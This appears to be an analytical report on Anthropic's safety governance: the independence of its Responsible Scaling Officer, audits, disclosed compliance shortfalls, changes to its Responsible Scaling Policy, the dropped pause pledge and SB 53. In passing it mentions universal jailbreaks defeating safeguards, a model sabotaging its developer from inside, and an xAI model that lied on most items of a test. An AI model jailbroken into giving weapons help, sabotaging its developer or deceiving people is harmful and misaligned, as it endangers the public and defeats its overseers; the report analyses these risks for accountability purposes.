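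Anthropic's leaders have also held models back. The company kept Model 2, its strongest system in July 2026, for internal use. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, to make choices in line with its mission. That is the company's own account, but a pause is costly and easy to verify. It shows that Anthropic's leaders can hold back a release. It is weaker evidence that the officer can, since nothing public shows an officer refusing a model that the chief executive wanted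 to release.

The argument against the arrangement is that Kaplan has conflicting incentives. He also leads the science that makes the models more capable, so as officer he approves work he helped direct. A bank would not normally let the same person be head of trading and chief risk officer, however honest that person was. As a co-founder, Kaplan presumably owns a large amount of stock in a company that is about to go public, and he will share control of the founders' 50.1% vote.

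Anthropic applies a much stricter standard to outsiders. Under the RSP, outside reviewers of a Risk Report, their superiors and their organization may not have any financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The trustees have no financial stake either. Neither the officer nor the chief executive could meet the reviewers' standard, yet the two can approve an ordinary Risk Report without anyone else's consent.

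On balance, the post has plenty of authority but little independence. It would not be hard to add independence while keeping that authority. The board could appoint and remove the officer, or a director chosen by the Trust could have to approve the most consequential releases. As it stands, the check works if Kaplan is willing to act against his own interests. He may well be, but internal governance is meant to work without relying on that.

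### Audits and outside checks

Other people inside Anthropic can check the two executives' work. The company must give the unredacted text of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, the RSP required Anthropic to share that text with all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic narrowed the rule because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Two hundred readers is still a lot, and most staff continue to get a lightly redacted version.

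Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the RSP. It published the results of one in October 2024. It admitted to a few lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better. Around the same time, it planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee and periodically review its security programs, though it called these plans non-binding. None of this amounts to an internal audit department that reports to the board, and the RSP doesn't require one.

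Anthropic already promised the roughly annual outside review of compliance in the October 2024 version of the RSP, so at least one should have taken place by now. It doesn't seem to have published any results, and the policy doesn't require it to. A published review would be the simplest way to show that the officer is doing the job, so the lack of one is probably the largest gap in the evidence for Commitment VI.

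The company has gone further in letting outsiders examine the risks themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess. People with that much access would be well placed to notice if the officer approved something over strong internal objections. But their job is to assess risk, and Anthropic has not asked them to audit how it makes decisions.

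Anthropic does well in comparisons with other companies, partly because most of them have so little in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, including whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and the median was 0%. However, the study assessed written frameworks. Anthropic's officer is also its chief science officer, so the role is "dedicated" only in a loose sense.

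Anthropic's openness probably helped it earn its B for governance in the AI Safety Index. The company has disclosed its reporting policy and the structure of the Trust, and it now publishes an annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) that ends with commentary from the trustees.

### The resources behind the roles

Commitment VI also requires sufficient resources, but there is little public evidence about them. Anthropic has not published a budget or headcount for the officer's work, or what share of Kaplan's time it takes. When he took over in 2024, the company was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling, which suggests it did not expect him to run the policy alone. The RSP makes the officer responsible for overseeing whether the work has enough resources, so Kaplan is again the main judge of this.

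Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that safety work is hard to prioritize and resource, and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It gives this as one reason for creating the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company has more than enough money, so any shortage would be of people, computing power or attention. The bioweapon filters that were off for eleven months, and the break-ins that went unnoticed until another company's disclosure, suggest that it was short of at least one of the three.

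## Checking whether Anthropic kept to its own rules

Commitment VI also requires Anthropic to adhere to Commitments I to V. The company does this mainly through the RSP, so its record of following that policy is the best test of its governance. It has admitted a few small breaches. The more serious disputes are about rules it changed before they could constrain it.

### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in 2024

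In October 2024, about a year after the first RSP, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls.

Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, but the company finished one round three days late. It said the extra time let its teams improve their methods. It then extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

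Another issue was that Anthropic changed its tests for whether a model could work autonomously. It replaced the placeholder tasks listed in the 2023 policy with tasks it considered a better measure of the same ability, but on one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first. The 2024 version removed this problem by no longer specifying tests in advance. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, using tests of its choice.

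Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated a model as a result, and began to track such gaps systematically.

The last shortfall concerned a safety margin. Anthropic had to retest a model whenever its effective compute (the computing power behind it, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to establish a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold, so that a model that passed could grow fourfold before the next tests without reaching the threshold. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer and had relied on rough predictions, because its methods could not produce confident ones. The new version of the rules required only informal estimates.

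Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is probably right given how limited the models of 2024 were. The missing techniques were the most serious shortfall, since their absence could hide a dangerous ability. For the other three, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had done. Some of this was sensible, as there is little point in requiring a margin that nobody can measure. Still, Anthropic acknowledged that precise predictions might become necessary later. By February 2026 it was struggling to rule out one of its thresholds at all, and the policy still had no measured margin.

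### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic put under ASL-3 safeguards. That day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had abandoned a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next tier, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition had to include both the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close. In May 2025 the policy described the abilities in general terms but did not include the tests.

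The original promise was meant to address the risk that a company could build a model first and then set the threshold for the next danger level just above whatever the model can do.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", because the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked. It also rejected the suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time, saying it had a "defined process" for changes, which required board approval.

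Anthropic appears to have followed procedure when it dropped the promise. It recorded the decision in the changelog for version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, and explained that dangerous abilities do not come in discrete levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the summary on its updates page mentioned only the new promise. The change was evidently easy to miss, since Obsolete had to add a clarification about where Anthropic had documented it.

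Obsolete also questioned the process. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but six months later Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

The second dispute was about who might steal a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard defines which attackers the company must be able to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before Opus 4's release, widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

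Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was a likelier route to that than theft, it said, because few employees could steal a model. For automated research, the concern was that a model could sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

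These arguments are reasonable, although Anthropic can't recall a stolen model the way it can patch a jailbreak. The timing is harder to defend, because the company narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the old one. The change is a fair example of the last-minute weakening of the policy that the Midas Project complained about two months later.

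Neither change was a breach, because Anthropic followed its procedure and acted before the old rules applied. The RSP also constrained the company that month. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. But a company that can always amend a rule before it applies can avoid ever breaking one, so a clean record is only modest evidence of adherence.

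### The end of the pause pledge

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 contains no such general commitment. These are the main changes, most of them identified by GovAI:

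| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pledge not to train or deploy | Promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment by Anthropic for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
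| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that misalignment risks are under control | No separate threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Public account of overall risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Public safety goals | No roadmap | Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised to keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones whatever its competitors did. But it dropped its promise to stop if future models needed more protection than it could provide.

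What remains of the pledge is in an appendix. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

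This leaves out what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no duty to wait. It clarified in April that it could still choose to wait, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The old pledge was never absolute either. According to GovAI, even the first RSP had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have had to press the US government for regulation.

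But the clause was in a footnote, and many people believed the pledge was binding. GovAI criticized Anthropic for failing to correct that impression. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

### Whether the rewrite broke Commitment IV

Commitment IV covers both a company's written policy and its conduct. The policy must set out a process under which the company goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its thresholds. In the extreme, the company must also refrain from developing or deploying a model whose risks it can't bring below those thresholds.

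The strongest argument that Anthropic broke its promise concerns the first part of the promise, because version 3.0 contains a procedure for going ahead when risk is high. If Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, it can still proceed, partly on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. It must then analyze the competition, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to secure regulation, in addition to getting any approval it needs from the board and the Trust.

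Those conditions are serious, but Commitment IV makes no exception for competition, and the UK government also announced the pledge without qualification. A policy that allows a company to proceed when risk is above an intolerable level does not meet a commitment to proceed only when risk is below it.

Anthropic's best defense is that, by its own assessment, it has never gone ahead with a model that Commitment IV would have forbidden. The company wrote in February that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen", and in August it rated none of the risks it assessed above "low". The preamble to the Seoul agreement also allows companies to change their approaches if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy.

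The escape clause is a weaker defense because it was part of Anthropic's policy, not the agreement with the two governments. Anthropic also adopted the wider version five months after the Seoul summit.

The preamble offers a better defense, but only on the broad reading, under which the commitments themselves can change. On the narrow and more plausible reading, Anthropic could not drop the promise to stop at an intolerable risk. It has therefore probably acted in line with Commitment IV while no longer having the process the commitment requires. Anthropic has not acknowledged this in the policy. Version 3.0 doesn't mention Seoul, and five months later the Transparency Hub still linked the RSP to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

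### The Midas Project and the Frontier Compliance Framework

The Midas Project renewed its criticism after the rewrite. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compared four developers and called Anthropic's case the most important, though not the worst, which was arguably xAI's. xAI's policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, but a week after publishing the policy, xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time. Anthropic had changed its rules without openly defying them, and Gallagher thought current law could not prevent such changes.

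California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying that developers would have to be publicly accountable for their frameworks' commitments or face fines. But instead of using the RSP to comply, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the RSP because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

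Anthropic's detailed promises are voluntary, so only its vague ones are legally enforceable. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic was following the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. That was about half an hour's revenue for Anthropic, whose annual revenue was then reportedly approaching $20 billion.

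When it announced the framework, Anthropic said the RSP would continue to set out what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. This is a fair reason for having two documents, because a company that could be fined for missing its most ambitious goals would probably set easier ones. The compliance framework is also broader than version 3.0 in one respect, since it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons.

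Anthropic also said the law would ensure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. The law did not prevent this because Anthropic acted openly and the pledge was in the voluntary document. Even if Anthropic had used the RSP for compliance, the pledge might not have survived, because, as Gallagher points out, nothing in current law stops a company from weakening its framework.

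### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while careless companies continued, they would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research. Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made similar arguments about the need for regulation.

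Kaplan was probably still the Responsible Scaling Officer. If so, he was defending the removal of a pledge he was in charge of carrying out, which is another reason to want a more independent officer.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a different reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

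This is a good argument against the old design, since a risk assessment is worthless if the company can't accept the consequences of an honest answer. It is also worrying, because Anthropic's governance is supposed to protect assessors from that pressure. The rewrite reduced the pressure by making the consequences milder, but it left the assessors no more independent.

GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but became more favorable as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred dropping it with an explanation because that was honest, and they thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly made up for the loss. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deployed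 models above a certain capability level. A staffing promise would have helped meet Commitment VI's requirement of sufficient resources.

GovAI was less troubled by the loss of the pledge partly because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The release pause of November 2026, which the RSP doesn't appear to have required, somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a binding rule. It also weakens the claim that a company can't realistically slow down alone, though holding back releases is a smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

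### The record since the rewrite

The missing bioweapon filters are probably the strongest candidate for a breach of the RSP. The eleven-month lapse began under the old policy, which required robust safeguards for general access but let Anthropic rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. Whether Anthropic broke the policy depends on how thoroughly it had vetted and monitored the contractors, which it doesn't seem to have explained publicly.

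The newer rules are harder to break because version 3.0 requires Anthropic either to keep its safeguards as described in a Risk Report or to track and report significant deviations. Anthropic reported this one in August, so it complied with that rule, though a strict reader could argue that it broke its separate promise to maintain ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic has also continued to adjust its thresholds. On 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by the August Risk Report, it clarified when automated research would meet the threshold. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress enough to keep it steady overall. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to capture runaway acceleration, and that steady progress might well stay steady. This is sensible, but it again narrowed a rule shortly before the rule might have applied.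 Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is a problem under the Seoul agreement, which, in AGORA's copy, says it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds.

The Roadmap's results have been mixed. In its October update, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met its goal for testing its safeguards more than two months early. An automated system competed with the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty program on eight questions, each tested against three generations of filters. It matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases, and took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

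Anthropic delayed or dropped other goals. It moved the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects from May to September to work on more general security improvements. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" them, although it had put little work into the physical security of its prototype. It also retired its alignment goal, which was about keeping its models in line with the constitution it trains them on. It had done less adversarial testing of its alignment arguments than it intended, and had stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing new. The Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, which is odd because the Roadmap is supposed to help make up for the lost pledge.

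GovAI had worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their promises. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It is unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced the others.

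As of early December 2026, no regulator, court or outside reviewer appears to have ruled publicly on whether Anthropic broke the RSP or its Seoul commitments. The independent METR review that Anthropic planned in August covers the cybersecurity incidents. SB 53 lets California enforce the compliance framework, but no one can enforce the voluntary RSP or the Seoul agreement.
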